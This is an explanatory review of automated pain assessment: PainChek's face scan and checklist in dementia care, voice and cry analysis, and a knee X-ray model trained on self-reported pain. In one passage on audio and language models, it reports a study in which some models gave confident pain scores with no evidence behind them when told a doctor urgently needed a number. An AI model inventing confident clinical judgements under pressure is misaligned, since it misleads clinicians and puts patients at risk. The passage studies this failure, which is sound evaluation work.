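If the software misses the tightened eyelids, the total drops to 6 and the app reports no pain, although the resident is still groaning and guarding a sore hip. Many residents score close to this cutoff. In *It only hurts when I move*, Burack, Mak and colleagues report average scores of 5.8 at rest and 8.2 after movement in a US trial.

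Many items on the checklist are also ordinary signs of dementia, so a confused resident who sleeps badly and avoids company could score 3 without being in any pain. A lower threshold would catch more pain but also cause more false alarms.

Most of the points in a PainChek score come from the carer. Atee, Hoti and colleagues (2022), in *Faces of Pain in Dementia*, analysed 22,194 assessments from routine Australian care. The average total was 5.0, of which the face scan contributed only 1.2. Each additional facial movement was associated with an increase of 0.23 points across the other five domains combined. This weak association could mean that the scan picks up pain that carers overlook, or that it adds noise.

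Some of the nine movements are not specific to pain. Raised cheeks and pulled lip corners together make a smile, and the software detected raised cheeks in 21% of the assessments that ended in "no pain". In *Associations between facial expressions and observational pain in residents with dementia*, Pu, Coppieters and colleagues examined 1,820 assessments of 46 residents and found no significant association between an adjusted PainChek score and raised cheeks, pulled lip corners or tightened eyelids. Atee and colleagues found that tightened eyelids were among the better predictors of a high score, but tightened eyelids themselves add a point to that score. Pu and colleagues want human observers to validate the facial analysis further before staff base clinical decisions on it.

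### Agreement with other observational scales

PainChek's developers chose its cut-offs to agree with the Abbey Pain Scale, on which an observer rates six signs from 0 to 3. They then tested the app against the same scale. *Pain Cues in People With Dementia*, a scoping review, lists two early Australian studies with 40 and 34 participants. Another review, *Digital Approaches to Pain Assessment Across Older Adults*, reports that this early work found a correlation of 0.88 with the Abbey scale.

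Babicova and colleagues repeated the comparison with 22 residents of one UK care home. A researcher used PainChek while a nurse independently used the Abbey scale, and their scores correlated at 0.82 across 302 paired assessments. The kappa for agreement on the pain category was 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The same two people did every assessment, and the nurse had worked in the home for six years, so busier or newer staff might agree less.

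Much of this research comes from people with a stake in the product. Mustafa Atee, Kreshnik Hoti and Jeffery Hughes declared in 2022 that they had co-invented the app and held shares in the company, where Hughes was chief scientific officer. Hoti and Hughes also co-wrote the UK study. Brett and Severn reviewed the evidence for Canadian health services in 2023 and found only studies funded by the company or conducted by its own people.

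Two years later, Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, who list no affiliation with the company, published a more independent test, *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (2025). They assessed 63 patients with dementia in two London general hospitals and compared PainChek with the Abbey scale and PAINAD, a five-item observational scale for advanced dementia. At rest, PainChek correlated at 0.76 with the Abbey scale and 0.53 with PAINAD. After movement, its correlation with PAINAD was 0.79.

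Sampson and colleagues conclude that the app is valid and reliable in this setting. But a correlation only requires two scores to rise and fall together, and the published category counts are less reassuring:

| Share of assessments showing pain | At rest | After movement |
|---|---|---|
| PainChek (7 or more) | 14% | 33% |
| PAINAD (2 or more) | 40% | 51% |
| Abbey (3 or more) | 43% | Not assessed |

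When patients were at rest, the app flagged at most about a third of those whom the Abbey scale flagged. The app's cut-offs come from care homes, where residents tend to have more severe dementia and therefore more of the behaviours on the checklist, so hospital patients may need a lower cut-off. Hospital staff may also be unable to answer the six questions that require a week's knowledge of the patient, although leaving these out barely changed the correlations.

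Two researchers using PainChek on the same patient at rest chose the same category 78% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.15. The researchers scored nearly every patient as having "no pain", so chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement. Gwet's coefficient, an alternative that is less affected by such lopsided data, was 0.76. Most of the agreement was on patients whom both researchers scored as free of pain, and there were too few others to show whether two users would recognise the same pain.

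### The US nursing-home trial

The largest validation study, registered as NCT06049732, took place in four nursing homes in Iowa and one in New York. *PainChek® US Validation Nursing Home Study*, a copy of the registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, lists PainChek as the sponsor and says the company trained the raters. Each week, two raters assessed the same resident at rest and after movement, one using PainChek and the other the Abbey scale, without seeing each other's scores. Burack and colleagues report 552 assessments.

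The company gives the results for 103 residents in its US user guide, on a page titled *Supported App Versions Operating Systems and Devices*. The retest column shows how often a second PainChek assessment gave the same category as the first.

| Category | Agreement with Abbey (95% confidence interval) | Target for agreement | Same category on retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% (88.7–96.8%) | Lower limit above 85%: met | 82% |
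| Mild | 69.1% (62.0–76.1%) | Lower limit above 73%: missed | 56% |
| Moderate | 75.0% (65.4–86.8%) | Estimate above 73%: met | 53% |
| Severe | 83.3% (66.7–100%) | Estimate above 73%: met | 25% |

The targets for moderate and severe pain were easier to meet because only the estimate itself had to exceed 73%. Under the rule for mild pain, the results for moderate and severe pain would have failed too. The company acknowledges that few residents had severe pain and that the app's ability to assess it remains uncertain.

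For a resident whose pain might go untreated, the reliability of a "no pain" result matters most. Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025), in *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*, reported a predictive value of 75.5% for that result. If the term has its usual meaning, the Abbey rater had recorded some pain in about one in four assessments that PainChek scored as pain-free. Hoti and Hughes, whose listed affiliation is PainChek, also co-authored this abstract.

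Some of the disagreement may come from the Abbey scale, because inconsistent scores on a comparison scale limit how closely any tool can agree with it. The Abbey scale's test-retest reliability was 0.59, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for PainChek.

### Validation without self-report

These studies all compare one observer's score with another's, so they can show whether PainChek could replace the Abbey scale, but not how often either tool misses pain. The two tools also include many of the same signs, which is why Sampson and colleagues expected them to agree. A resident who lies still and silent will score low on both, much as the ventilated patients in Waydhas and colleagues' study did on another such scale. PainChek has a much longer checklist and might miss pain less often, but its agreement with the Abbey scale can't show whether it does.

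The rise in scores after movement is some evidence that the app responds to pain, since moving a sore joint hurts. But moving a person with dementia can also frighten or annoy them, and the app gives points for distress and for resisting care, which weakens this evidence. In the London hospitals, PainChek scores at rest correlated about as strongly with a scale of general discomfort, which covers symptoms such as breathlessness, as with PAINAD (0.56, ignoring the sign, and 0.53).

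Researchers could also test PainChek by giving residents a painkiller or a placebo and seeing whether scores fall further with the painkiller. Another check would be to compare PainChek scores with the answers of patients who can still report their pain. Sampson and colleagues write that self-report was not possible in their population, yet 24 of the 62 patients whose dementia severity was recorded had very mild or mild dementia. Some may have been too ill to answer, or without their glasses or hearing aids, but answers from only some of them would still have allowed a comparison that the other studies lack.

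### Two million assessments and no treatment records

In *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor to increased professional caregiver burden*, Hoti, Vahia and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,125,022 PainChek assessments of 89,230 residents, made between 2018 and 2023. They say that, to their knowledge, this is the world's largest database of pain assessments. PainChek supplied the data, and Hughes is again a co-author. About 53% of the residents scored above 6 at least once.

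The study was about the strain on carers. Hoti and colleagues picked 11 PainChek items that earlier research had linked to this strain, such as aggression and altered sleep, and tested whether each was associated with moderate or severe pain. Ten were. The odds of moderate or severe pain were 12 times as high when the carer had ticked "distressed". But a tick for "distressed" also adds a point to the pain score, so the two would tend to occur together even if distress were unrelated to pain. The researchers acknowledge that this overlap may inflate the associations, and advise readers to read them as showing symptoms that occur together.

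The database is useful for learning how staff use the app and which signs they record. It contains nothing on medication, so it cannot show whether a high score led to a painkiller or whether the painkiller worked. It also has no information on other illnesses, such as urinary infections, which can cause confusion that the app counts towards pain. Falling scores would be hard to interpret for the same reasons, since a sedative could make a resident quieter without relieving pain.

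Many residents may not have a second score. In the smaller Australian dataset, at least half of the residents had only one assessment, while 23 had more than 200. Scores also varied with who did the scoring. After statistical adjustment, Atee and colleagues found average scores ranging from 7.2 to 19.5 across care homes and services, and dementia consultants gave higher scores than nurses. The residents may have differed, though, and consultants probably see more difficult cases.

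Evidence that PainChek leads to better treatment is scarce. In 2021, Babicova and colleagues knew of no study of its effect on clinical outcomes, and in 2023 Brett and Severn found none of its effect on pain management. Brett and Severn did find an Australian analysis that valued the app's health benefits at $1.4 billion over a decade, but it assumed that the app would reduce years lost to disability by 5% among people with dementia and moderate pain. In its *PCK Quarterly update*, the company lists fewer falls and lower use of antipsychotic and analgesic drugs among its positive outcomes. Less use of antipsychotics would be welcome if staff had been sedating people who were in pain. Less use of analgesics could mean that staff had stopped giving unnecessary drugs or that more pain was going untreated.

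### Ethnicity and skin tone

Participants in the early studies were 90% to 100% white, according to Brett and Severn. PainChek's website says the participants in the US trial had "diverse ages and skin tones", but its user guide says they were less diverse than the US population. The guide states that race and ethnicity did not affect the results, but it gives no agreement rates by group, and a trial of 103 people could easily miss a substantial gap. The London sample was more mixed (23% of patients were Black), but Sampson and colleagues did not report accuracy by ethnicity. Atee and colleagues had no data on it.

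Brett and Severn describe a study of Australian care homes in which Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander residents had lower total PainChek scores than non-Indigenous residents. The difference disappeared when the researchers used only the face scan. Brett and Severn suggest that carers may have been biased, or may have lacked training in how people from these communities show pain. If so, the automated face scan was fairer than the carers' ratings. But similar face scores do not prove that the scan was equally accurate for both groups, because nobody knew how much pain either group was in.

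Software can also fail to find a face, as FaceReader often did with computer-generated Black faces in pain. PainChek's *Warnings and Cautions* tell staff to correct the lighting or other cause and try again, then use another observational tool or postpone the assessment if the scan still fails. This is better than silently recording "no pain", but a resident who is too agitated to scan may be agitated because of pain, and postponing the assessment delays relief. None of these studies reports how often scans fail for people with different skin tones.

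### The FDA order of October 2025

In October 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed PainChek to be sold in the United States. Because no equivalent device was on the market, the FDA (2025) created a new category, "pain assessment software in non-communicative adults", and placed it in Class II, the middle of its three risk classes. The app is for non-verbal nursing-home residents with a diagnosis of moderate to severe dementia. Trained health professionals, including nursing assistants, may use it on prescription, but only alongside other clinical information. The FDA's order does not cover hospital patients like those in London.

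The FDA lists falsely low scores as a risk because they could lead to "failure to treat a patient's pain", whether the software or the user is at fault. Falsely high scores could lead to inappropriate treatment. To limit these risks, the order sets special controls, which also apply to later products of the same type:

- **Clinical testing:** The manufacturer must test accuracy and test-retest reliability in the intended patients, under realistic conditions and against "a relevant clinical reference standard".
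- **Software:** It must verify the software, analyse its hazards and describe the algorithm in detail.
- **Usability:** It must show that the intended users can operate the device and interpret the result after reading only the instructions.
- **Labelling:** It must publish the test results, the demographics of the people tested and a description of the population used to develop the algorithm. It must also name any groups for whom the device may work less well or has no validation, and warn that the device is not a stand-alone diagnostic tool and that misreading its output carries risks.

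These controls do not resolve the problem of validation. Another observational scale can serve as the reference standard, as the Abbey scale did in PainChek's trial. The order sets no minimum sensitivity, and manufacturers do not have to show that residents get more pain relief. Manufacturers must disclose known weaknesses in particular groups, but the controls do not explicitly require separate accuracy figures by race or skin tone, so a company that does not look for gaps may have little to disclose. The special controls do not require a study after approval, although the usual duty to report adverse events applies.

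The labelling rules do give nursing homes useful information. PainChek warns in its *Introduction* to the US guide against using the face scan on people who cannot fully move their faces, for example because of a stroke or Parkinson's disease, or on people with severe depression, anxiety disorders or schizophrenia. These conditions are common in nursing homes, so a home that buys the app will still need another way to assess many of its residents.

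### Residents who can still answer

A diagnosis of moderate or severe dementia is not enough to tell whether someone can report pain. Some people with severe dementia can still answer a simple question, and the same person may manage it in the morning but not in the evening. Atee and colleagues say that the company's training tells staff not to use PainChek on anyone who can report pain reliably. Staff learn to check by asking a question such as "Do you have any pain, aching or soreness?"

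The carer decides which residents can report their pain reliably, and the US trial worked the same way. A carer can give up on a resident's answers too soon, replacing the best available evidence with a checklist, or keep relying on answers from a resident who can't report reliably.

US nursing homes seem prone to the second mistake. Resnick, McPherson and colleagues studied 156 residents of seven Maryland homes in *Pain Assessment in Nursing Home Residents Living with Dementia* (2026). All the residents had recent evidence of pain or were being treated for it. Staff mostly relied on the federally required assessment's questions about pain in the past five days. They used an observational assessment for only 14 of the 66 residents with the most severe cognitive impairment. Of the residents who answered the questions, 13% reported pain, whereas researchers using PAINAD during activities such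 as bathing or walking saw signs of pain in 27% of the whole sample.

The researchers counted a single PAINAD point as pain, while Sampson and colleagues required two, so some of the 27% may have been false alarms. Painkillers may also have been working. But some residents who can't remember the past five days may still be able to answer the "right now" question that Booker and colleagues recommend. Asking it could produce self-reports from residents whose pain an app would otherwise have to assess.

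When staff ask a resident whether she is in pain, a simple "yes" deserves more weight than a "no". If she says that her hip hurts, staff have a reason to examine it, even if she can't remember when the pain began. A resident who says "no" may have misunderstood the question or forgotten pain she felt getting out of bed, so staff still need to watch her move.

PainChek's checklist has items for groans, sighs and sounds such as "ouch", but none for a plain statement that something hurts. Suppose a resident with dementia and arthritis says "my hip hurts", groans and guards the hip while a carer turns her. She gets one point each for the groan, the guarding and the painful condition, and nothing for what she said. Unless the carer or the scan finds at least four more signs, the app will classify her as having no pain. Acting on that result would override her self-report. It would also be a testimonial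 injustice in Fricker's sense if the carer dismissed her words merely because she has dementia. A version called PainChek Universal adds a numerical rating scale for people whose ability to report comes and goes. Brett and Severn mention an Australian trial of this version, planned for 200 patients on geriatric wards, that will measure analgesic use, delirium and length of stay.

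## Hearing pain in speech, groans and cries

PainChek depends on a carer to notice a groan and tick a box, but other software analyses the sound itself. Suppose a man recovering from surgery says "it's an eight" in a tight, hurried voice, then groans as he turns over. A transcript would include his pain score but not the groan or how he spoke. Software that measures his pitch, loudness and pauses may miss the score. Software that analyses groans and cries could also help newborns and people with dementia who no longer speak.

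### From a recording to a pain level

Alhudhaif (2025), in *Pain Level Classification from Speech Using GRU-Mixer Architecture with Log-Mel Spectrogram Features*, describes a typical system for speech. The program trims or pads each recording to three seconds and divides it into overlapping windows of about an eighth of a second. For each window, it calculates the sound's energy in each of 64 frequency bands, spaced roughly as human hearing separates pitches. This produces a spectrogram, a grid of numbers with time along one side and frequency along the other. A neural network processes the grid forwards and backwards in time, so its output for each moment reflects the sounds before and after. The program averages these outputs and converts the average into probabilities for mild, moderate and severe pain.

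Other researchers choose the features themselves. Li, Dong and Vesal (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, calculated 88 standard measurements for each clip, including pitch, loudness, the balance of high and low frequencies, and the small irregularities that make a voice sound rough. A person can then check which measurements change with pain.

### How pain changes a voice

Li and colleagues used recordings from the *TAME Pain* dataset (Dao, Schneiders and colleagues, 2025). Its 51 participants held a hand in painfully cold or comfortably warm water while reading aloud sentences unrelated to pain. At about every fifth utterance, they rated their pain aloud from 1 to 10, and the researchers applied each rating to the sentences just before it.

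Li and colleagues analysed 41 speakers and found that 34 of the 88 measurements changed noticeably with pain. When people were in more pain, they spoke louder than usual (r = 0.41) and at a slightly higher pitch (r = 0.16). Two common measures of roughness hardly changed.

*What can speech tell us about pain?* (Gonzales, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports a different pattern. The researchers applied heat to the forearms of 25 healthy adults, at a temperature each had rated 6 out of 10. The participants talked faster when speaking freely and held a vowel more quietly, but their pitch did not change, and the heat had no significant effect on reading aloud. Only three of roughly 20 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The paper also cites a study in which people with chronic pain spoke more slowly, although its participants were older. A model that learned from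 the cold-water recordings to associate loud speech with pain could therefore misjudge someone with long-term back pain. According to *Leveraging voice biomarkers to quantify chronic pain*, a rapid review, researchers have not agreed on which vocal markers matter clinically or what thresholds to use.

Talking can also reduce pain. Participants in the heat experiment reported less pain while they spoke. During a one-minute monologue, their ratings were an average of 3 points lower on a 20-point scale. Software that needs a minute of speech may therefore slightly reduce the pain it measures.

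### Accuracy on unfamiliar speakers

Alhudhaif trained a model on TAME Pain and reported 83.9% accuracy at separating "pain" (ratings of 4 or more) from "no pain" (1 to 3). When choosing between mild, moderate and severe, the model correctly identified only 100 of 220 severe clips. It classified 64 as moderate and 56 as mild.

Even these results are probably too good, for several reasons:

- The paper says that the test speakers were absent from training, but it also describes an 80/20 split that balances only the pain levels. Such a split would put the same people on both sides, along with neighbouring sentences that share a single rating.
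- Alhudhaif kept the version of the model that scored best on the test set.
- The test set is too large to have left out the clips in which people state their ratings, so the model could have learned the sound of the numbers.
- The same type of model distinguished cold water from warm with 86.8% accuracy, so some of what it detected may have been cold rather than pain.

Li and colleagues ran a stricter test, using only the neutral sentences and keeping 10 speakers out of training. A classifier based on the 88 measurements reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 65.7%, where chance is 50%. Another, using the internal representations of the audio language model Qwen2.5-Omni, reached 74.1%. De and Pavuluri (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, also tested on new speakers and obtained an AUROC of 0.62 with a simpler classifier. They also caution that their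 classifier may partly detect cold. Voices seem to contain some information about pain, but much less than Alhudhaif's figure suggests.

General-purpose audio models did not use this information at all. Li and colleagues tested seven, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-realtime, and asked them to judge single clips:

| What the clip contained | Balanced accuracy, pain or no pain |
|---|---|
| A neutral sentence | 48–50% |
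| The speaker's own rating, said aloud | 89–99.7% |

Most of the models answered "no pain" to nearly every neutral sentence, whereas GPT-realtime answered "pain" for 85% of the clips without pain. Gemini 3.1 Pro could almost always tell which of two altered clips was louder or higher-pitched, so it detected these differences without connecting them to pain. When the researchers added the measurements to its prompt as text, its accuracy at picking which of two clips from one speaker was recorded in pain rose from 52% to 82%, and to 89% when they removed the audio. The benefit disappeared when it had to judge a single recording.

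Language models that receive only a transcript have even less evidence to work from. De and Pavuluri confirmed that the words of the neutral sentences predicted pain no better than chance, then asked seven models to score them. Six almost always declined. When told that a doctor needed a number immediately, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a confident score in 53% of trials and the small model Llama 3.1 8B did so in 76%. The fragment "10 inches" received a confident 10 out of 10. Some newer models also gave scores under this pressure, but nearly always with low stated confidence.

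### Groans and newborns' cries

Research on wordless sounds has concentrated on babies, partly because older patients sometimes stifle their cries, according to the survey *Towards Intelligent Pain Monitoring Systems*. In *AVPENet*, Naouali and El Othmani (2026) recorded 215 newborns in intensive care during heel pricks and other needle procedures, but also 213 adults in an emergency department or pain clinic, for instance during dressing changes or physiotherapy. The recordings yielded 3,247 three-second clips with sound and video.

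The labels differ between the two groups. Adults rated their own pain from 0 to 10 every 10 seconds. Three nurses rated the newborns' pain using the Neonatal Infant Pain Scale, an observational scale from 0 to 7, which the researchers rescaled to 0–10.

In AVPENet, one neural network converts the spectrogram into 512 numbers and another does the same for the face. A further step lets each set of numbers influence how much weight the other receives, so a grimace could count for more when a groan accompanies it. The test set had 650 clips from 86 people who were absent from training. These are the average errors in points out of 10:

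| Input | Newborns | Adults | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 1.62 | 1.32 | 1.47 |
| Video only | 1.35 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Both | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

Sound was less informative than the face, even for newborns, but adding it to the video reduced the error. For clips with pain of 7 or more, the error using both was 1.21.

As with PainChek and the Abbey scale, a small error for newborns means only that the model's scores were close to those of human observers. Crying accounts for up to two of the seven points on the newborn scale, so software that detects crying directly reproduces part of the observers' score.

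The adult result has a different problem, which is that some clips may include the spoken rating the model is meant to predict. Some participants gave their ratings aloud during the recordings, and the published audio processing has no step for removing speech. The paper also has inconsistent figures. The abstract gives the adult error as 0.91 instead of 0.84. The reported accuracy at sorting clips into low, moderate and high pain is 81.4% overall, but 78.5% for newborns and 81.2% for adults, which is impossible for two groups of equal size. Another team needs to check these figures, and Naouali and El Othmani acknowledge that they have not tested the model on independently collected data.

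Studies of cries alone can be much smaller. Alhudhaif summarises one by Salekin and colleagues with 31 newborns, in which the model assessing each baby had not been trained on that baby's recordings. The best accuracy was 96.77%, which would match 30 correct answers out of 31. Another network reached 83.87%, which would match 26, so the gap between them may represent only four babies.

### Whose voices the datasets include

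*Survey on Pain Detection Using Machine Learning Models* (Fang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) lists several public datasets with sound. The table also includes TAME Pain and a Spanish collection, the *Chronic Pain Audio Dataset*.

| Dataset | People recorded | Label |
|---|---|---|
| TAME Pain | 51 adults, average age 21 | Self-report |
| SenseEmotion | 45 healthy adults | Strength of the painful stimulus |
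| X-ITE | 134 healthy adults | Strength of the painful stimulus |
| EmoPain | 22 adults with chronic back pain | Self-report and observers' ratings |
| Chronic Pain Audio Dataset | Patients aged 24 to 84 with muscle or joint pain | Pain level described in words |
| YouTube | 142 infants having vaccinations | Observational scale |
| USF-MNPAD-I | Newborns in intensive care | Observational scales |

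Among the studies of voices and cries described here, only AVPENet's reports accuracy for different groups. The average error was 0.82 for men, 0.85 for women, 0.92 for newborn boys and 0.96 for newborn girls. It was 0.83 for white adults, 0.87 for Black adults, 0.89 for Hispanic adults and 0.91 for Asian adults. It was 0.81 for adults aged 18 to 35 and 0.91 for those aged 56 to 75.

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the table lists only 11 Asian adults, 17 people in the oldest group and nobody over 75. The counts by ethnicity add up to 213, the number of adults in the whole study rather than in the test set. Either the counts are wrong or the results include people the model trained on. The errors are for sound and video together, so they do not show whether the sound analysis alone is fair. They also do not show which groups' pain the model underestimates, because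 an average error treats scores that are too high and too low the same.

TAME Pain has 26 women, 22 men and 3 non-binary participants, but the three studies that used it do not compare accuracy between these groups. De and Pavuluri tested language models for racial bias by changing the race stated alongside a transcript. They found no significant difference, but they had few usable comparisons, and the result does not show how software handles different voices. None of these studies reports accuracy by accent, or trains a model in one language and tests it in another.

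There is even less evidence about illnesses that affect the voice. Williams, Schneiders and colleagues (2024) had patients affected by stroke, autism and learning difficulties in mind when they began recording English speech for *Predicting acute pain levels implicitly from vocal features*. Several of these researchers later created TAME Pain, but the studies based on it report no results for such patients. AVPENet's researchers excluded newborns with neurological conditions that affect the voice or face.

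One study, *Can the Vocal Expression of Intellectually Disabled Individuals Be Used as a Pain Indicator?*, did record people with intellectual disabilities, but only nine of its 30 participants had recordings clear enough to analyse. Seven of those nine had cerebral palsy. The recordings included moaning, crying and yelling both with pain and without it, so a program that treated every moan as pain would raise false alarms.

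The lack of testing matters because software can easily mistake a person's normal voice for a sign of pain or calm. Li and colleagues' correlations compare each speaker with their own usual voice. With a new patient, a model can only make comparisons with the people in its training data, so it might score a naturally loud talker as being in pain and miss pain in someone whose illness has weakened their voice. When Li and colleagues lengthened the pauses in a clip, their classifier became less likely to detect pain. A patient who pauses to find words after a stroke, or while speaking a second language, might therefore seem more comfortable than they are. Painkillers and sedatives can have a similar effect because they can blunt emotional expression, as Cascella, Zarrella and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence strategies for emotion recognition in cancer pain research*.

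AVPENet avoids one such error by scaling every clip to the same peak volume, so a distant microphone does not make a patient seem calm. But this also discards overall loudness, one of the features most strongly associated with pain in the cold-water recordings. It would be better to record patients when they are comfortable and measure changes from there. That recording could be made before planned surgery, but not for someone in constant pain.

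### When the patient says "eight out of ten"

A system might analyse how a patient says "eight out of ten" and return a 5. If its labels were self-reports, as they were for TAME Pain and the adults in AVPENet, its developers trained it to predict the number the patient has just given, so by their own measure of accuracy it is wrong by 3 points. The disagreement is no evidence that the patient exaggerated. Labelling by stimulus strength instead would not help much, because the model would then estimate how hot a probe was, and people differ in how much the same heat hurts.

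Some developers nevertheless want to improve on patients' own reports. Alhudhaif describes how Tsai and colleagues tried to address shortcomings in self-reported pain scores during emergency triage in Taiwan. Their model, based on patients' voices, was 72.3% accurate at detecting pain and 54.2% accurate at distinguishing three levels of pain.

When a patient reports severe pain, software that sorts pain into three levels can only err by rating it too low, as Alhudhaif's model did with 120 of 220 severe-pain clips. Li and colleagues warn that automated assessment could harm patients by dismissing pain that is not clearly audible.

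The case for listening to the voice is stronger when a patient reports little pain, since stoicism or fear can lead people to understate it. If a man says "two" in a strained voice, a high machine estimate could prompt a nurse to ask again, which would take little time. With an AUROC near 0.62, though, many of these prompts would be false alarms, and nurses might start to ignore them.

The audio models Li and colleagues tested mostly avoid such conflicts because they repeat what the patient said. When the researchers gave four of them only the acoustic measurements of the spoken ratings, their accuracy fell close to chance. If such a model returns an 8 for this patient, it adds nothing to the number a nurse could have written down.

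## A knee X-ray model trained on patients' reports

Most people with an arthritic knee can tell their doctors how much it hurts, but their reports often disagree with their X-rays. When Black patients reported more pain than their X-rays seemed to justify, researchers mostly looked for causes outside the knee, such as stress. In 2021, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues tested another explanation, that standard X-ray grading misses some of the damage that causes pain. They trained a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from X-rays, then checked whether its estimates accounted for Black patients' reports better than the grades did.

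### The pain that X-ray grades leave unexplained

Radiologists usually grade knee osteoarthritis on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 (no visible sign) to 4 (severe). They base the grade on features such as bony spurs and a narrowed gap between the bones. Kellgren and Lawrence developed the scale in the 1950s in white British populations, so it may work less well for other groups.

Pierson and colleagues used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US government-funded study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at risk of it. Participants had repeated X-rays and completed the Knee injury and Osteoarthritis Outcome Score (KOOS), a questionnaire that covers how often each knee hurts and how badly it hurts during activities such as straightening the leg. The pain score runs from 0 (extreme pain) to 100 (no pain).

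Black participants' scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of the other participants, 97% of whom were white. The typical Black participant was in more pain than three-quarters of the others. Black participants also had more visible damage, with 56% of their knees graded 2 or higher, compared with 46% of all knees. But the difference in damage explained little of the gap, because among people with the same grade, Black participants still reported pain 9.7 points worse.

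The cause matters for treatment because a doctor who attributes the extra pain to stress might suggest counselling, while one who suspects the joint is more likely to consider physiotherapy or surgery. Black participants had about a fifth lower odds of knee surgery than other participants, and more than twice the odds of taking opioids.

### Training a network on reported pain

The network took an X-ray of both knees and predicted the KOOS pain score for one of them. To steer it towards medically relevant features, Pierson and colleagues also made it predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade and 18 other features that radiologists record. During training, the network adjusted itself to reduce this quantity:

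(reported pain − predicted pain)² + λ × sum of (recorded feature − predicted feature)²

The number λ sets how much the radiologists' features count relative to pain. These features served only as extra labels, so the network can assess a new patient from the X-ray alone. The final estimate combined the outputs of the five best versions of the network.

The researchers trained and tuned the network on 25,049 knee images from 2,877 people and tested it on 11,320 images from 1,295 people. No one was in both groups, unlike in Green and colleagues' study of the shoulder videos, so the network could not do well by recognising individuals.

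The choice of label was crucial because a network trained to reproduce the Kellgren-Lawrence grade would also miss whatever the grade misses. Pierson and colleagues trained such a network to check their methods, and it accounted for 87% of the variation in the grades. But even a network that reproduced the grades perfectly could explain no more of the racial gap than the grades themselves.

Many developers use labels other than pain. *Forecasting knee arthroplasty surgery with deep learning*, for example, describes a model that predicts who will have a knee replacement. A 2026 review, *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, covers 33 studies of such predictions. Eight used surgery as the outcome, and only two used worsening symptoms alone. The surgery models had the highest median AUROC (0.87, against 0.79 for symptoms), but the review notes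 that having surgery also depends on access to care. If Black patients with painful knees get fewer operations, a model could predict surgery accurately and still underestimate how many of them need it.

### How much of the gap the model explained

To measure the gap between people with equally damaged knees, Pierson and colleagues fitted this equation:

reported pain = a + b × (1 if Black, 0 if not) + c × severity

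Here b is the difference in reported pain between Black participants and other participants with the same severity. The researchers fitted the equation once with severity measured by the radiologists' grade and once with it measured by the model's estimate. They did the same for income and education.

| Gap in KOOS points | Unadjusted | Same grade | Same model's estimate | Explained by grade | Explained by model |
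|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other participants | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

The percentages come from unrounded figures. The 95% confidence interval for the share of the racial gap explained was 3% to 16% for the grade and 33% to 56% for the model, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Among the observations that also had an MRI scan, about a fifth of the total, radiologists' scores of the scans explained 2% of the racial gap, compared with 52% for the model.

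These results are evidence that Black patients' reports reflect something physical that the grades miss. People use pain scales differently, which could in principle create a gap between two groups' average scores without any difference in pain, but differences in scale use would not normally appear on a knee X-ray.

The model predicted pain better than the grade even when its estimates were reduced to five levels, each holding as many knees as the matching grade. Pierson and colleagues found that these levels agreed with the grades for only 49% of knees. The model also did more than reweight the 19 features that radiologists record, which together accounted for only 73% of the variation in its estimates. Among people who started with the same pain score, those with worse estimates were more likely to be in severe pain at later visits.

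The remaining 6.1 points could come from damage that X-rays don't show or that the network failed to detect, or from causes outside the knee. According to a summary by UNC School of Medicine, an article on the study argues that doctors will also need to address psychological and social factors, including the stress that racism causes. Pain worsened by stress is still pain under the IASP definition, so a cause outside the knee would be no reason to doubt the patient.

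### Retraining without Black patients

Pierson and colleagues also tested how much the mix of people in the training data mattered. They retrained the network without any Black participants and compared it with five networks trained on equally large sets that excluded some of the other participants instead. All six networks explained more of the racial gap than the grade did. The network trained without Black participants explained 2.3 times as much as the grade, or about 20% of the gap, while the others averaged 4.9 times as much. Removing people with low incomes or without degrees had similar effects.

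Using self-reports as the label therefore helped even when none came from Black patients, but including their reports roughly doubled the benefit. Pierson and colleagues conclude that diversity in the training data helps reduce disparities. *Assessing Pain Research*, a review of new methods, calls the study's result uncommon, because machine learning more often maintains or worsens existing inequalities.

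### Who would qualify for surgery

Patients with higher Kellgren-Lawrence grades are more likely to get a knee replacement, although formal guidelines require only some evidence of damage. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that makes a knee eligible for replacement if the patient reports severe pain and the grade is 3 or 4. They then replaced the grade with the model's estimate, setting the cut-off so that the same total number of knees counted as severely damaged.

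The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. The share that were in severe pain but did not qualify fell from 51% to 40%. The share that qualified also rose from 10% to 13% for people with lower incomes and from 9% to 14% for people without a degree.

These figures show how much the choice of severity measure could matter, but not how many people would benefit from an operation. The researchers did not observe surgeons' decisions, and they know of no trial showing that the benefit depends on how the knee looks on an X-ray. They also defined severe pain broadly, as any KOOS score of 86.1 or below. *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (Hill, Byrum and colleagues, 2023) describes that cut-off as only "symptomatic".

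Both rules require patients to report severe pain and have an X-ray that confirms it. With the model, nearly two-thirds of the Black patients' knees in severe pain (40 of every 62) would still not qualify.

### Why the model cannot check one person's report

The model explained much of a group difference but predicted individual pain poorly. Its estimates accounted for 16% of the variation in reported pain (R² = 0.16), compared with 10% for the grade. Guessing the average pain score for everybody would give a typical error of 16.2 points, the standard deviation in the dataset. The model's estimates reduce that only to about 16.2 × √(1 − 0.16) = 14.8 points, and the grade reduces it to about 15.4.

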